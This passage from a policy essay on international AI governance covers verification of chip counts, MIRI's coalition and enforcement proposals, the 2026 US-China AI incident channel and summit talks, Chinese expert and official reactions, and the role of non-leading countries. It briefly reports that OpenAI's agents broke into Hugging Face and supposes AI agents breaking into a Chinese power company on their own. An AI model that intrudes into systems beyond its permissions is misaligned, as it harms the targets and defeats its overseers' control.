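Existing chips are the largest gap, because a new registry would miss those already sold or smuggled. An H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice, it needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days to reach 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in the American state laws. That number of chips is about a tenth of Epoch AI's lowest estimate of those smuggled into China through 2025. The smuggled chips are probably scattered among many owners, who would have to bring them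 together or link their sites. Still, an agreement that began without an honest count of existing chips could leave a lot of computing capacity hidden.

The problem will shrink as old chips fail or become obsolete, but it could grow again if developers find ways to train strong models with less compute or across many small sites. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would then be much less attractive.

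Checks on chips also can't show whether a company is keeping to Amodei's waiting period, because it can switch the same chips from answering customers' questions to running automated research within a day. To tell which use is happening, someone has to see the company's records or work inside it. China would have to admit similar evaluators to DeepSeek or Alibaba, and the US government would have to trust them.

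In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo argues that verification tools would let both countries slow down without relying on trust, as verification did for nuclear weapons. But governments haven't yet built and tested a full verification system for AI. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress recommended that the US use its talks with China to prepare one, and that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technology. They could start that work before agreeing on any limit.

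### The danger of stopping halfway

MIRI itself gives the strongest warning against a partial agreement. If only some countries join, "the most cautious and responsible actors slow down while the reckless race ahead". A single careless project outside the agreement could then undo everyone else's restraint. Companies outside would have no safety costs and could sell cheaper products, so companies inside would lobby their governments to leave. Researchers might move to countries that hadn't joined, and members might secretly send banned work there.

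Beyond the usual worry about relocation, a half-finished agreement could make the average frontier developer less careful than before. It might also lead members to threaten or attack projects outside the agreement, which could start a war.

MIRI's answer is that the coalition should make it difficult and unrewarding to stay outside:

- Members would get access to shared computing for useful applications, and poorer members would get technical help and pay less for monitoring.
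- Members could ban imports of AI services from countries outside.
- Outsiders couldn't buy advanced chips, and their existing ones would gradually wear out.
- Members would pay former AI researchers to do safer work, so that outsiders would find it more expensive to hire them.
- If a country still moved towards superintelligence, members would impose sanctions, then use cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable its hardware.
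- A country that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its registered clusters, and members could still act against it afterwards.

This is a good answer for a country like Brazil, which couldn't replace the chips it lost, but it doesn't work for China. China has its own chipmakers and large data centres, and because it also has nuclear weapons, no American president could safely order the destruction of its hardware if it stayed outside the agreement. MIRI in effect accepts this, because it calls the United States and China necessary members and says that countries with very large numbers of chips must join.

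MIRI's historical examples are also less reassuring than they seem. It cites sanctions on North Korea and sabotage in Iran as ways to deal with countries that pursue forbidden weapons, but North Korea got its weapons anyway. The nuclear treaty is still valuable because one more nuclear state doesn't end the world. MIRI believes that one superintelligence could, so by its own standard the coalition could not afford to fail even once.

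The warning applies less to milder measures. A testing law that delays a developer by a few days or weeks doesn't let reckless rivals race ahead, and it can reduce the danger even if no other country ever passes one. The warning applies most to long slowdowns, so those most need conditions that let a country end them if others don't join.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York and kept chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that week, both governments said they would set up a channel for such incidents. They also planned a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a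 new AI safety channel*).

Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company on their own, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack, and Washington would need a quick way to explain. But according to the experts quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, neither government had publicly defined an "incident" or said who would answer the call.

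Both governments also lack the information they would need to share. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, explains that no federal law requires American developers to report safety incidents, although some state laws do. The federal centre that tests AI models has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, several agencies share responsibility for AI, and many of the best technical experts work at institutes that can't demand access to companies' models. National reporting rules would make the channel more useful, even if the two countries wrote them separately.

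Bessent had said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but there was little sign of progress in November. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for coordination on safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced they would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details.

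Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed that humans should take part in all major military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would check it. The agreement doesn't limit how powerful their models become, even if both governments keep to it.

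Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, apparently held no separate follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What Chinese experts and officials say

At a forum in Hong Kong shortly before that report, two senior Chinese AI specialists rejected a general slowdown. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said, "Development is paramount." Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with their own interests.

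Their positions leave room for agreement. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which are similar to the ones that worry Amodei most. Gong wants compulsory incident reporting and pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules haven't stopped innovation. He suggested that the two countries agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. This would supply the definition missing from the September channel without requiring either country to slow down.

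Chinese officials were harsher about Amodei's plan. A Foreign Ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while proposing restrictions on China.

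Xiang's criticism is partly right, even though it appeared in state media, because Amodei does want to widen the American lead. Someone can sincerely fear both an AI disaster and a Chinese lead, but Chinese officials can't easily tell which fear motivates a given proposal. They might find a limit more credible if it also bound American companies from the first day and inspectors could confirm that they complied.

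The Chinese government may also accept limits at home that it would reject if they came from the United States. Delo reports that it has sent officials to AI laboratories to discuss possible restrictions on releasing the most advanced models. If both countries adopted similar rules for their own reasons, they could later agree to recognise and check each other's rules.

### Is a treaty realistic?

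Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thought Trump felt able to approve talks because he was confident of the American lead, so the talks might not survive if China caught up. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That opposition is hard to reconcile with an international agency, though less so with a deal between two presidents.

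Some advocates of pacing agree that a slow, orderly process is unlikely. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, describes an emergency in which the president has to decide quickly about recursive self-improvement, security and China, using whatever plans are ready. A deal with Beijing could follow within a few phases. In that case, research on verification would be worth doing before any negotiations began, because a crisis would leave no time to start it. A crisis could also make the two governments less willing to agree, especially if each blamed the other for it.

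A writer at AI Impacts asks why a pause should be so difficult when four of the people in the race (Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei) say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. The writer suggests they could talk to one another and to China's leader, then work out how to check compliance. This is a useful reply to people who treat the race as inevitable, but the writer underestimates the obstacles. The four have boards and investors, can't lawfully agree on everything, and don't control Meta or any Chinese developer.

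A narrower agreement looks more likely to me than a treaty on the speed of development. The two governments have accepted the idea of reporting incidents, Chinese experts have asked for common definitions, and American companies are starting to create the records that reports would need. On 3 December, signers of the White House Accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of this commits anyone to slow down, but governments are unlikely to agree on how fast AI should advance if they can't agree on what counts as an accident.

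### Countries outside the leading few

An agreement among a few countries would affect billions of people whose governments had no part in it. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a closed group will struggle with verification and legitimacy if it leaves out large parts of the world. It was responding in June 2026 to Amodei's earlier proposals. His September plan does include a global step, but that step is about authoritarian governments and gives little role to countries like Kenya or Indonesia.

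An agreement could reduce the risk without these countries, but over time they could weaken it by hosting data centres, buying smuggled chips or welcoming researchers who want to avoid the rules. They might also have little reason to help. MIRI notes that monitoring would cost small countries more in proportion to their economies, and controls on chips would keep them dependent on the leading powers. Trump added to that dependence in November when he said he would penalise American companies that tried to build data centres abroad.

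China has offered other countries an alternative. Xi has called for an AI governance framework among developing countries, wants the United Nations to take a leading part, and presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source models just as its talks with Washington began. An agreement that restricted the strongest open-weight models would deny these countries models they can now use for free.

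The agency Belfield proposes would enforce rules and also share research and access, much as the IAEA helps its members use nuclear energy. MIRI's proposal would also offer members supervised computing. The leading countries would probably have to provide such benefits from the start if they wanted others to report illegal data centres and refuse smuggled chips.
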